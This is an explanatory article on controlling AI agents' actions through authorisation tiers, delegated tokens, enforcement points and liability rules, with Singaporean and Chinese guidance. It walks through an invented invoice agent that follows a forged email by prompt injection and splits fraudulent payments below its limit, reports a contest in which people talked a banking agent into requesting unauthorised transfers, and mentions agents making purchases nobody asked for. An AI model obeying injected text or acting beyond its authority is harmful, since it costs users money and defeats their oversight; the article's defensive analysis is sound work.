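# Authorisation tiers, audit logs and liability rules for AI agents: what they cover and what they miss

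## AI agents and the three controls on their actions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions in other software or in the world. If a chatbot is asked for a letter to a supplier, it writes the text and a person decides what to do with it. An agent given the same job may also send the letter, correct the supplier's address in a database and pay what the firm owes. Businesses already use agents to write code, answer customers and close IT tickets, and they rely on three controls to manage these actions. Authorisation tiers sort actions into those an agent may take alone, those that need approval first and those that are forbidden. Audit logs record what the agent did and who approved it. Liability rules determine who pays when the agent causes harm.

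There is no sharp line between agents and ordinary software, as IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and technology, acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a system has more agency the more directly it acts in the world, the longer it pursues a goal, and the less a person intervenes or specifies the steps. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), Reed, Austria and colleagues say that the user has goal autonomy, deciding what to achieve, while the agent has solution autonomy, working out how. The person who sets the goal has therefore usually not seen the steps in advance, and some of them may surprise that person.

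The damage an agent's unexpected behaviour can do depends on its action-space and its autonomy, which IMDA treats separately. The action-space is the range of actions open to the agent through its tools and its permissions on those tools. Autonomy is the degree to which it can decide for itself how to proceed. A coding agent that can change any file but waits for a person's approval at each step has a large action-space and little autonomy. One that searches a company's files as it likes but cannot alter them has a small action-space and a lot of autonomy.

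### From a request to an effect in another system

Most current agents are built around a language model, which on its own only produces text. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes how developers add a planning method that breaks large tasks into smaller ones, a memory outside the model, and tools. Tools are ordinary software functions such as a database query, a browser or a payment interface. The program that runs the model gives it a description of each tool. When the model's output contains a correctly formatted request (a tool call), the program executes it and returns the result for the model to use in its next step.

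*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines the term broadly, to include requests to read a mailbox as well as requests to send money. This makes sense because text in the mailbox may change what the agent does next. The paper also cites a count of 177,436 tools in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Developers created these tools between November 2024 and February 2026, and a growing share of them act on other systems.

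The same review gives the example of a person who asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The agent splits up the job and hands the booking to a second agent, which has a search tool and a payment tool. The search returns a fare of $847. The second agent issues a tool call that names an operation (charge a card), a target (the payment service) and the details (the amount, the user's stored card, the airline). Before the call takes effect, it goes through an enforcement point, the component that checks tool calls against the rules. The enforcement point compares the call with what the user delegated, which is a flight to Tokyo next Tuesday for at most $1,500. The call passes, and the payment service charges the card. A record links the charge to both agents and to the user's original request.

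Until the payment service acted, the agents had produced nothing but text and a search. Now money has moved, in a system that neither agent runs. (This is how the process ought to go. Surapani and colleagues found no standard way to carry the whole chain from user to second agent along with the payment request, or to withdraw the authority if the user cancels halfway.)

The check in this example combines authentication, which establishes who is making a request, with authorisation, which establishes whether the rules permit the action. Even when the payment service has verified that a request comes from the booking agent, it should refuse the charge if the fare is $1,900 or the flight goes to Osaka. A model's decision to call a tool is only a proposal, so another component has to make both checks before the action goes ahead.

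South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, show the practical difference with another flight purchase. A user could paste a credit card number into the agent's instructions and ask it to stay within a budget. The budget holds only while the model follows the instruction, and an attacker who manipulates the model can get round it. Alternatively, the user could authorise the agent at a booking service that stores the card and enforces a spending limit. The model cannot change that limit, so it still applies if the model makes a mistake.

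### Who knows what, and who can change what

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), a white paper that OpenAI published in December 2023, distinguishes three parties who shape what an agent does. The developer trains the model. The deployer builds or runs the agent on top of that model, writing the standing instructions, connecting the tools and providing the interface. The user starts the agent and sets its task. The agent's actions also affect third parties, who took no part in setting it to work.

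One company can hold more than one role. In the white paper's example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI was the developer because it trained the model, and a deployer because it ran the infrastructure that connected the model to tools. The company that built the app around the model was the other deployer. The customer who told the assistant which meetings to arrange was the user.

Technical papers and European law can use different terms for the same party. The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, calls the developer the "provider". Reed and colleagues point out that the party they call the user is the Act's "deployer". A firm that buys a finished agent and puts it to work is therefore a user in the sense above and a deployer under the Act.

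Knowledge is spread unevenly along this chain. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know the weaknesses of their models but not how others will use them. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm may occur, and they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Users understand their own business best but may never have heard of a weakness found further up the chain. Commercial secrecy explains part of this. In other cases the supplier does not know about the risk either, or the risk comes from how two components interact and appears only once the agent is in use. A user could not learn about this last kind of risk even by asking every supplier, because none of them knows about it.

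The parties also differ in what they can observe. According to Chan and colleagues, the deployer can generally see all of an agent's outputs, while a tool provider sees only what concerns its own service. An airline, for example, sees the ticket purchase but not the conversation that led to it. The deployer could see that conversation but may have chosen not to store it, out of respect for the user's privacy.

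Control is just as divided. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have blocked any action without explicit approval, the user could have denied the agent purchasing power, and even the airline could have required a human's consent. Since all of them could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others, and the blame may fall on a party that could not reasonably have done anything. Kolt uses an older term for this, the "many hands problem". This case is fairly simple because the missing precautions are easy to list in hindsight. It is harder to say who should have acted when the fault lies in a combination of parts that each worked as its maker intended.

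### Before, during and after an action

The three controls act at different times. Authorisation tiers apply before a tool call takes effect, so they can prevent harm if someone has already written a suitable rule. Audit logs record what the agent does as it works. Logs cannot stop an action themselves, but a person or program monitoring them may intervene. Liability rules apply after someone has suffered a loss and determine who must pay for it.

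In practice, the controls don't always act in that order. Kolt gives liability two aims, to compensate people who suffer harm and to make those who build and operate agents more careful, and liability can serve the second aim before any harm occurs. A claim for compensation also needs evidence of who caused what, which the log can provide. A deployer may also move an action into a stricter tier after reading the log.

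All three controls are older than AI agents. Tiers come from security engineering, and Surapani and colleagues trace the requirement to check every tool call independently to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. Its principles include least privilege (a program gets only the permissions it needs) and complete mediation (the system checks every access). Logs are modelled on auditing and supervision. Chan and colleagues compare them with the financial audits that shareholders use to watch managers, and with the records that governments keep of their decisions. Liability is based on tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful harm, and on the law of agency, which governs one person (the agent) acting for another (the principal). Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American agency law, a principal is liable for wrongs that an agent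 commits within its actual authority, and for the principal's own negligence in selecting, training or supervising the agent. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents, which is why Kolt borrows the concepts of agency law without arguing that courts should apply it directly to AI.

OpenAI had already listed approvals, monitoring and attribution together in its white paper, and had argued that at least one person or company should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. Researchers developed these ideas over the next two years. In 2024 Chan and colleagues assessed identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and asked who in the supply chain could operate them. In January 2025 South and colleagues extended OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols people already use to let one application access their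 account with another, so that a service could verify which person an agent acts for and within what limits. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the preprint of Kolt's article, appeared the same month and addressed the law. Kolt warns in part that supervisors may not keep pace with systems that act at great speed and scale, and that a fine cannot deter software that has no stake in money, so penalties have to fall on the people and companies around the agent.

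### An invoice agent and a forged email

In an invented example, a firm uses an AI agent to handle its invoices. The agent reads incoming mail, looks up suppliers in the firm's records, updates their bank details when they change, and pays the invoices. A software company built the agent on another company's model and runs it for the firm. The firm is the user, the software company is the deployer, and the suppliers are third parties.

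The firm has sorted payments into tiers by amount:

| Payment | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to €500 | The agent pays alone |
| Above €500 and up to €10,000 | A named employee must approve |
| Above €10,000 | The agent may not pay |

A forged email that appears to be from a supplier gives a new account number. The agent treats the text as an instruction, a weakness known as prompt injection, and changes the supplier's bank details. It then makes 18 payments of €480, a total of €8,640, to the new account, which belongs to a fraudster.

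Authentication worked throughout, because every request came from the firm's own agent. Each payment was also within the agent's authority, because it was €20 below the limit. If the agent had tried to send the €8,640 in one transfer, the named employee would have had to approve it, but the tiers contain no rule about totals. They also do not cover the change of bank details, which involves no amount but determines where every later payment to that supplier goes.

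Even a fully accurate log of these events would not prevent the firm from losing €8,640 if nobody read it in time. If the money cannot be recovered from the fraudster, the firm, the software company and the model's developer may each have reasons why another should bear the loss. They also knew different things beforehand. The developer may have known how often its model obeys instructions hidden in emails. The software company knew that the agent could edit bank details without asking anyone. The firm knew its suppliers and could have told a routine change of account from an odd one. The firm's bank saw 18 small transfers from a regular customer.

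## How actions are sorted into authorisation tiers

An authorisation tier scheme is a rule that takes an action and its context and returns "allow", "ask" or "refuse". "Allow" lets the action take effect at once, "ask" holds it until a person approves, and "refuse" blocks it with no option to approve. The action is the tool call with all its details, such as a payment of €480 to a particular account. The context is anything else the rule uses, such as who set the task, what the agent has already done that day, or where the account number came from.

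The firm with the invoice agent has about the simplest scheme possible. Its table uses one detail of the action, the amount, and no context. A scheme should also cover every tool call the agent can make. The firm's table had no row for changes of bank details, so the system allowed them by default.

### Sorting actions, rating agents and regulating sectors

People also use the word "tier" to describe how independent an agent is or how strictly a government should regulate an industry. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels of autonomy for a whole agent and treats the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. IMDA cites the essay and uses four levels of its own. They range from a person directing and approving every step to the agent working without approval, though someone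 may audit its actions afterwards. The invoice agent needs approval only above a set amount, which puts it at IMDA's "agent operates, human approves" level. That is a fair description of how the firm works with its agent, but it doesn't specify whether the agent may edit bank details.

Governments that rate sectors by risk attach heavier duties to medicine or energy than to entertainment. A sector's rating affects what a company must do before it puts an agent on the market, but it is a poor guide to the risk of a single action. A hospital's agent may only book meeting rooms, while an office agent with access to personnel files could leak someone's medical history.

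### What makes an action risky

IMDA's framework includes reversibility in its table of factors that affect how serious a mistake is. An agent that schedules meetings can usually undo its errors, but one that emails people outside the firm can't. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, contrasts a mistaken purchase, which may be refundable, with an intimate disclosure, which nobody can take back. Many actions are in between, such as bookings that can be cancelled for a fee. Vogel recounts how an investor asked an assistant to find open dinner reservations and it booked a table, leaving him with a $200 cancellation fee.

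The tier also depends on the size of the possible loss, the sensitivity of the data and the effects on outsiders. An agent that can only read may still do damage if it repeats customer records in the wrong place. An agent connected to another company's service can leak data to that company or disrupt the service with too many requests. IMDA counts access to external systems twice, because it increases the possible damage and because text from outside may contain a prompt injection, which makes a mistake more likely. IMDA's other likelihood factors are the agent's autonomy and the complexity of the task.

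These tables are for judging a planned use of an agent as a whole. A later version of IMDA's framework adds a case in which a company applied similar criteria to types of request. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, the automation company Dayos built an agent that handles internal IT tickets, and assessed every type of ticket for severity of impact, reversibility and feasibility of human oversight. Feasibility matters because some actions happen too fast or too often for anyone to check, so "ask" is not workable and the company has to either allow or refuse them.

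A list of criteria still doesn't determine how to weigh them or where to set thresholds. For example, IMDA gives payments as an example of irreversible actions that may need approval, but also describes set-ups in which only payments above a chosen amount need it.

### The cost of asking

Suppose *p* is the chance that an action is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is wrong, and *k* is the cost of asking a person. Letting the agent act alone costs *p* × *L* on average. Asking costs *k*, if the person catches every error. The agent should therefore ask when

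*p* × *L* > *k*.

Invented figures for the invoice agent show how this works. An employee who costs the firm €45 an hour needs four minutes to check an invoice, so each question from the agent costs €3. The agent has made 500 payments without an error, so the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, puts its error rate below 3/500, or 0.6%, with 95% confidence. A cautious firm would use 0.6%. The two sides of the inequality are then equal at €3 / 0.006 = €500, which is the limit in the firm's table.

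| Action | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay €480 to a long-standing account | 0.6% | €480 | €2.88 | Allow |
| Pay €5,000 to a long-standing account | 0.6% | €5,000 | €30.00 | Ask |
| Pay €480 to an account changed last week | 2% | €480 | €9.60 | Ask |
| Change bank details because of an email | 2% | €8,640 | €172.80 | Ask |

The 2% is a guess at the share of emailed requests to change an account that are fraudulent. The loss in the last row is the amount the firm pays into the new account before anyone notices, €8,640 in the example. By this estimate, the change of bank details was the action the agent most needed to ask about.

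The inequality decides only between "allow" and "ask". Refusing makes sense when there is a cheaper safe way to get the job done. Say that the approver misses one wrong payment in ten, and that two employees can make a payment by hand for €9 of their time, with practically no risk of error. For a payment of €10,000, asking costs €3 plus a remaining expected loss of 0.1 × 0.006 × €10,000 = €6, which also comes to €9. Above that amount it is cheaper to keep the agent out of it, hence the top row of the firm's scheme. (Allowing for missed errors also moves the lower limit, from €500 to about €556. How well people really perform as approvers is a separate matter.)

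Most of the sorting criteria can be included in *L*. If the firm's bank could usually recover half of a misdirected payment, the loss would halve and the limit would rise to €1,000. Sensitive data is harder to include, because nobody has a good figure in euros for a leaked medical record. Effects on outsiders are easy to leave out, because a firm doing this calculation will naturally count its own losses. If a mistake harms a supplier or a customer, the firm will underestimate *L* and set the tier too loosely, unless a contract or a liability rule makes it pay. A fixed rule may be safer than a calculation in such cases. Vogel wants safeguards in place before any assistant spends money, shares sensitive data or changes who can access an account.

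*p* is the least reliable number here, because the 500 clean payments measure only how often the agent errs on ordinary invoices. A fraudster who finds wording that works on the model will succeed far more than 0.6% of the time, and can also choose the amounts.

### China's three classes of decision

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the two government bodies responsible for economic planning and for industry issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. An official of the Cyberspace Administration cited leaks of private data, unauthorised actions and loss of control over agents' behaviour as reasons for the document, according to Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). The document is also a plan to promote the agent industry.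 In the full translation, Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, 19 of the 38 numbered items list uses for agents, from factory scheduling to court paperwork.

Item 6 calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may take by itself. An agent must not go beyond what its user authorised. These classes resemble "refuse", "ask" and "allow", but not exactly, because a user can give authorisation in advance. An agent authorised to pay the electricity bill every month, for instance, need not ask each time.

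Item 6 also gives users a right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and to make the final decision on them. A user can exercise that right over a calendar entry by deleting it afterwards, but a final decision on a bank transfer is of very little use once the money has gone. A strict reading of the item would therefore keep irreversible actions out of the autonomous class. The text contains no such rule and doesn't assign any action to a class, so it leaves open whether an agent may pay an invoice alone.

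Item 11 sorts fields of use. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide which uses to permit and apply measures such as filing requirements, testing and product recalls. Lower-risk fields, such as entertainment and office work, rely on companies' self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The invoice agent does office work but also moves money, and the item has no test for deciding which group it belongs in.

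### What is binding in the Chinese text

The translated text of the Opinions contains no commencement date, penalties, duty to keep logs or liability rule, though secondary accounts differ on when enforcement starts and whether companies must keep logs or accept liability. Item 7 proposes only to explore blockchain and related technologies to make agents' behaviour traceable in key uses. Item 13 encourages platforms to write user agreements that define each side's rights and duties. The nearest thing to a sanction is the voluntary credit rating in item 14, which industry bodies run and which can count against a company for hiding defects. The filing, testing and recalls in item 11 sound more like obligations, but regulators are to impose them in accordance with existing laws and standards, so a company would have to consult those to find its actual duties.

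Some of the confusion probably comes from forecasts. In its commentary on the translation, Geopolitechs expects agents in finance or medicine to need much stricter auditing and liability frameworks, which a hurried reader could mistake for a summary of the rules. Dates are another source of error. The *China* entry on the Opinions in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital regulation records their adoption on 8 May and nothing later. A different set of rules, on AI services that imitate a human personality, took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before then, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reported that two large chatbot services would close their "AI agent" functions on that day. Some users objected because the agents had long been their companions, which suggests that these were more characters to talk to than software that pays bills.

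*China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, accurately calls the document "implementation guidelines". Binding law may follow, since the State Council's 2026 legislative plan asked for faster work on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. In September, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 treated the risks of agents separately, from design to decommissioning. Huxiu's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the emerging system of permissions for agents, discusses the guidelines and the framework, and judges the assignment of responsibility to be the system's least mature part.

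### Singapore's list of checkpoints

Singapore's framework, released in January 2026, is also guidance. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

On the sorting of actions the framework is much more concrete than the Opinions. IMDA recommends that organisations define checkpoints at which an agent needs approval, and gives examples:

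- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or taking a final decision in a medical or legal matter;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- anything for which the user has asked to be consulted, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The delivery route shows why a scheme needs context. The route itself is not forbidden, and the agent has to ask only because the choice is unusual. A firm that followed this list would probably have caught the forged email, because the agent edited a supplier's bank details, which are sensitive data. However, the framework does not require firms to follow the list.

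The two governments also differ over who decides what an agent may do. In Singapore the organisation that deploys the agent decides, and its users may add limits of their own. In China state bodies set the direction and determine the permitted uses in sensitive fields. The University of Hong Kong's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026), a short note with the same Chinese title as the Opinions, calls the Chinese approach top-down and the Singaporean one bottom-up. The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer compared thirteen documents on agents from around the world and found that they share words such as "oversight" and "accountability" but use them for different ends. According to his abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China’s Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026), Singapore's purpose is market integrity and China's is modernisation under the direction of party and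 state. An agent cleared for one country may therefore not satisfy the other, despite the similar vocabulary.

### Tiers that change while an agent runs

The firm's limits don't change until somebody edits them. IMDA sees this as a gap in current authorisation systems, which typically use fixed scopes, because agents in complex settings need permissions that vary with context, risk and task.

The cost rule offers a simple way to adjust a limit to the agent's record. After *n* payments without an error, the rule of three puts the error rate below 3/*n*. If a question costs €3, the limit in euros then equals *n*, so it is €100 after 100 error-free payments and €500 after 500. If the software company replaces the underlying model, the count returns to zero, and the agent has to ask about every payment until it has built up a new record.

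Shajari (2026) generalises this idea in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. The principal sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do. Below that ceiling, the agent's effective authority depends on current evidence that it can be trusted, and that evidence must be both valid and applicable to present conditions. If the agent's model is replaced, a test report on the old model may be genuine, and so valid, but it does not apply to the new one.

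An agent's authority can shrink even if the agent stays the same. In Shajari's example, a firm has tested a trading agent under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity, and lets it trade alone. When a severe disruption hits the market, the model, tools and credentials stay the same, but the test results no longer apply. The system may respond by lowering the agent's position limits, requiring a person's approval, or letting it only recommend trades. New evidence can restore the lost authority, but only up to the ceiling.

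Shajari defines "stricter" formally. Authority *A* is contained in authority *B*, written *A* ⪯ *B*, if *A* is no more permissive than *B* in any respect. Every request that *A* permits is then also one that *B* permits:

{*q* : *q* ⊨ *A*} ⊆ {*q* : *q* ⊨ *B*}

Here *q* stands for a request, and ⊨ means that the request satisfies the limits. Effective authority must always stay within the ceiling. Some pairs of schemes can't be ranked this way. If the firm halved the agent's payment limit but also let it edit supplier records, the new scheme would be neither stricter nor looser than the old one, though a manager may present it as stricter.

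A changing tier also creates a timing problem, because the agent's trading limit can fall after the system approves and queues an order but before the order goes out. Shajari's solution is to number each state of the agent's authority. If an order was approved under number 41 and the current number is 42, the order fails the last check and has to go through authorisation again.

Shajari tested the design with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker. The software refused unlisted actions, reduced and restored authority as the evidence changed, and rejected outdated orders. This shows that the mechanism can work in one simulated setting, and Shajari does not claim that it prevents harm elsewhere. The mechanism also works only if someone measures the right thing. When the forged email arrived, the invoice agent had the same model and the same error-free record as the day before. That record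 came from honest mail, so it no longer applied, but the firm measured nothing that would have revealed this.

### Actions nobody classified

Agents work out their own steps, so one will eventually attempt an action that the scheme doesn't list. Default refusal means that such an action is not allowed. In Shajari's system, for example, the enforcement point rejects any consequential action that is not on the list of permitted ones. Actions that only fetch information are not automatically allowed either, since they may disclose something or use up resources. Under default refusal, the invoice agent could not have changed the supplier's bank details, and the 18 payments would have gone to the supplier's real account.

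Default refusal makes an agent less useful. Suppliers change banks, and an agent that can't record a new account will keep paying into the old one until an employee steps in. The people who deploy an agent also want it to find routes they hadn't thought of, and default refusal blocks those. Ou (2026), in *Default Security Paradigms for AI Agents*, describes how years of building products for businesses made "restrict first, unlock later" a reflex, and asks whether it is the right default for AI products. People may also tire of refusals and write a broad permission to stop them. A row that lets the agent "update supplier records", for example, would let it change bank details again, this time with official permission.

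A milder default is for the agent to ask about anything unclassified. This seems better for the invoice agent, since a question costs €3 and genuine changes of account are rare. It works less well for an agent that constantly tries new things, or one that runs at night when nobody is there to answer. For those agents, refusal is the safer default for actions that write, send or pay, and the firm can list harmless lookups as allowed.

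Both defaults work only if the enforcement point can identify what an action is. This is easy when the agent has a tool called "change bank details". But IMDA points to a newer kind of agent that operates a computer and browser as a person would, and can do anything a person could do there. Its tool calls are clicks and keystrokes. The click that opens an invoice looks much like the click that confirms a transfer, so a rule has to take into account what is on the screen, and a list of permitted tools provides little protection.

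### Small permitted actions that add up

Default refusal would not have helped if the fraudster had sent 18 false invoices for €480 each, because the table has a row that allows payments of that size.

The 18 payments all go to the same account, so if one is fraudulent, the others almost certainly are too, and a single question about the account would cover them all. That question costs €3, while the payments carry a combined expected loss of 18 × €2.88 = €51.84, so asking is worthwhile. Applying the cost rule to one payment at a time gives the opposite result, because each expected loss of €2.88 is less than the €3 cost of asking. Adding up the losses doesn't change that result if the rule still counts 18 separate questions, which would cost €54.

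To make that comparison, the scheme has to include earlier payments in the context. The firm could require approval once payments to one account exceed €500 in 30 days. The first payment of €480 would still go through, but the second would bring the total to €960, so it would need approval. If the employee then spotted the fraud, the firm would lose €480 instead of €8,640.

The effect of such a rule depends on which payments it adds up and over what period. A fraudster with 18 accounts could collect €480 in each. Totalling payments by supplier would catch this if all the accounts were listed under one supplier, but not if the invoices came from 18 invented suppliers. A patient fraudster could take €480 every 31 days. If the firm ran several agents, each with its own running total, the fraudster could spread the invoices among them. Wider groupings and longer periods close these gaps, but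 they also stop more legitimate payments, because any busy firm pays out more than €500 a month. A cap on the agent's total spending avoids the need to choose a grouping, but it treats legitimate and fraudulent payments alike.

An agent's spending is easy to total, but other permitted actions can do harm in combination without producing a total to monitor. For example, an assistant with permission to read a confidential file and permission to send email can leak the file. Vogel advises that permission to read an inbox should not automatically become permission to send from it. This deals with part of the problem, but some assistants need both permissions. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through a system. A firm could use such a map to set a tier rule that any action using an account number from an outside email needs approval, whatever the amount. The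 same approach can protect confidential data, with a rule that an agent must ask before it sends anything outside the firm after opening a confidential file. Both rules require the enforcement point to have a record of what the agent has read as well as what it is about to do.

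## How permission passes from a person to an agent and is enforced

A tier scheme sets which actions an agent may take. A bank that receives a payment request from an agent also needs evidence that somebody with the right to make the payment has passed that right to the agent. The usual evidence is a token, a piece of data that a program sends with its request. Unlike a password, which lets whoever holds it do everything its owner can do, a token has a scope that limits it to certain data, amounts and dates.

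### A chain of ever narrower tokens

Suppose the software company behind the invoice agent splits it in two. The main agent reads the mail and works out what the firm owes, and a sub-agent deals with the bank. Permission could then travel like this:

1. The firm's finance manager logs in to the bank and approves a token for the main agent. With it, the agent may pay suppliers up to €500 at a time until six in the evening.
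2. The main agent finds an invoice for €480. It gives the sub-agent a narrower token, good for one payment of at most €480, within ten minutes, to the account on file for that supplier.
3. The sub-agent sends the bank a tool call for the payment, together with the token.
4. The bank checks the call against the token and pays.

Authority may only shrink along such a chain. Surapani and colleagues call this narrowing attenuation. In Shajari's notation, with ⪯ for "no more permissive than", the rule is

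*A*(sub-agent) ⪯ *A*(main agent) ⪯ *A*(manager).

The rule limits the damage from errors further down the chain. If the main agent mistakenly writes €5,000 into the sub-agent's token, the bank should still refuse anything above €500, since the main agent cannot pass on more than it received. But the bank has to check the whole chain. If it checks only the last token, it will allow payments of up to €5,000.

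Macaroons, a kind of token that dates from 2014, make it practically impossible to widen a token. Any holder can add a limit, but only the issuer can remove one. The bank keeps a secret key *K* and uses a function *H* that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. It stamps a new token with

*s*₀ = *H*(*K*, token number).

To add a limit, the main agent computes

*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, "at most €480")

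and hands over the limit and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. The sub-agent can add another limit in the same way. It can't drop the €480 limit, because it would need *s*₀ to produce a valid stamp without it. The bank knows *K*, so it can recompute every stamp and spot a token that somebody has altered.

Surapani and colleagues note that such limits help only if the service that verifies the token can interpret them. For example, a bank can enforce "at most €480" but can do very little with "only for invoices we really owe".

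Time limits are imprecise too. A token may outlast the agent's task or expire halfway through it. Surapani and colleagues call the first problem authorisation decay, meaning that a permission that was right at the start becomes stale as the work goes on, so a call that was acceptable as the first step may not be as the fiftieth. They suggest tying tokens to a task or a number of uses as well as a time limit. Constant requests for renewal, like constant refusals, may push people into granting a broad permission.

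### What OAuth and the Model Context Protocol provide

OAuth 2.0 already handles the first step, in which a person gives permission to software, for ordinary applications. The application sends the user to an authorisation server, where the user logs in and sees what access the application is requesting. If the user agrees, the server issues a token with a scope, a lifetime and an audience, meaning the service that should accept it. The application never receives the password, and the user can withdraw its access without changing the password.

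OAuth scopes are usually coarse, which is a problem for agents. A scope such as "email.send" lets an agent send email but does not specify the recipient, subject or task. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets an application ask for permission for one particular transaction. Another extension, token exchange, lets one service obtain a token to act on someone's behalf at another.

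Somebody still has to translate the user's request into limits. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "triage these tickets", which states a goal and leaves the model to infer the steps. A machine could instead check an authorisation envelope, a list of permitted operations, objects and recipients, with a time window and a limit on further delegation. An agent that writes its own envelope may, if manipulated, ask for more than the user meant, but requiring the user to write it removes much of the convenience.

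Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) builds on OAuth, but the protocol's June 2025 specification made it optional. A server on the web that uses it must accept only tokens issued for that server and must not forward them to other services. This prevents a token for one service from giving access to another, but each server's operator still decides what a caller may do with each tool.

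Practice lags behind even these rules. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) cites a security audit that found at least 492 MCP servers exposed without authentication or encryption. It also cites a flaw in Microsoft's Azure MCP server that an attacker could exploit with a valid credential, so authentication would not have been enough. Surapani and colleagues report research showing that MCP servers often run with broad access to their host machines.

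### What the enforcement point checks, and where it sits

Tokens have no effect unless a component checks them on every call. According to Surapani and colleagues, this enforcement point should consider the chain of principals, the operation, its target and details, the delegated scope, the time and stage of the task, and where the information behind the request came from. In the invoice example, most of these are easy to supply. The bank can verify the manager's approval, the amount and the expiry time, but it does not know that the account number came from an email.

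An instruction to the model can't replace this check, because a model follows instructions only with some probability. Suppose training and filters have reduced the share of malicious emails that an agent obeys to 2%, and that each attempt is independent. A fraudster who sends 100 emails still has a chance of

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

of succeeding at least once. A €500 limit at the bank gives the same answer to the hundredth request as to the first. Surapani and colleagues accept that better training reduces the number of bad requests, and treat it as a useful first filter. They want the binding decision to come from a separate component, partly because training optimises a model for measurable objectives that only approximate what its designers intended.

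They compare six places for that component:

| Place | What the check can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Tool name and details | Misses tool calls that take another route |
| In the program that coordinates the agents | Task, steps and sub-agents | Works only within that framework |
| In a wrapper around each tool | Tool and details | Misses hidden side effects |
| At a gateway in front of the tools | Target, operation and token | May not know the task or what influenced the call |
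| Around the operating system | Files, network and programs | Cannot judge the purpose of an application's action |
| At the service itself | Resource and operation | Often knows only who holds the token |

Surapani and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, because a check close to the model has more context about the task but is easier to bypass than one at the service. The firm could have the coordinating program check that each payment matches an invoice, and have the bank enforce the limit on the amount.

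More context helps only if it is reliable. If the enforcement point relies on the agent to state the purpose of a payment, an agent that has mistaken a forged email for a real one will report that it is paying a supplier. The check meant to catch that mistake will then approve the payment.

### A contest to talk a banking agent out of its money

Uchibeke tested a check of this kind, the Open Agent Passport. A passport is a signed file that lists an agent's capabilities and limits, such as a maximum amount per transaction. Before each tool call, the program running the agent pauses and sends the call to a policy engine. The engine refuses the call if the passport is inactive, if the capability is not listed, if no policy exists for that capability, or if the call breaks the policy's rules. The call is also refused when the service is unavailable, unless the operator has configured it otherwise.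 The decision doesn't involve a language model and took a median of 53 milliseconds, excluding network time.

The test was a public contest in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. It had five levels. Uchibeke compares the lowest and the highest, which used the same model, interface and policy engine but different policies:

| | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
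| Policy | Any merchant, high limits | No capabilities, $0 limit |
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

At level 1, the model refused to request a transfer in 202 attempts, about a quarter of the total. The other 586 reached the policy engine, which blocked only 5 because the policy allowed nearly everything. Seven of the successful attempts came before the engine was fully connected. At level 5, people again got the model to request transfers in many sessions, but the engine denied them, and no one claimed a $5,000 prize.

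A policy with no capabilities and a $0 limit blocks legitimate transfers as well as fraudulent ones, so disconnecting the agent from the bank would have produced the same score of zero. Elsewhere the paper describes the level 5 policy as permitting transfers to listed recipients within limits, which would be a more demanding test. The result does show that manipulating the model did not get attackers past the check, but not that a policy can allow a firm's real payments while stopping fraudulent ones. The reported results include no rate of wrongly refused payments.

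There are other reasons for caution. Participants chose their own level, mostly used persuasion rather than technical attacks, and faced only a banking agent. Uchibeke also founded the company that develops the system. The specification includes an "escalate" decision, equivalent to "ask", but the reference software did not yet implement it. Version 1.0 checks each call separately, so it would not have caught the firm's 18 payments to the fraudster based on their total. A list of permitted account numbers could have stopped them if the agent could not edit it.

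### The confused deputy

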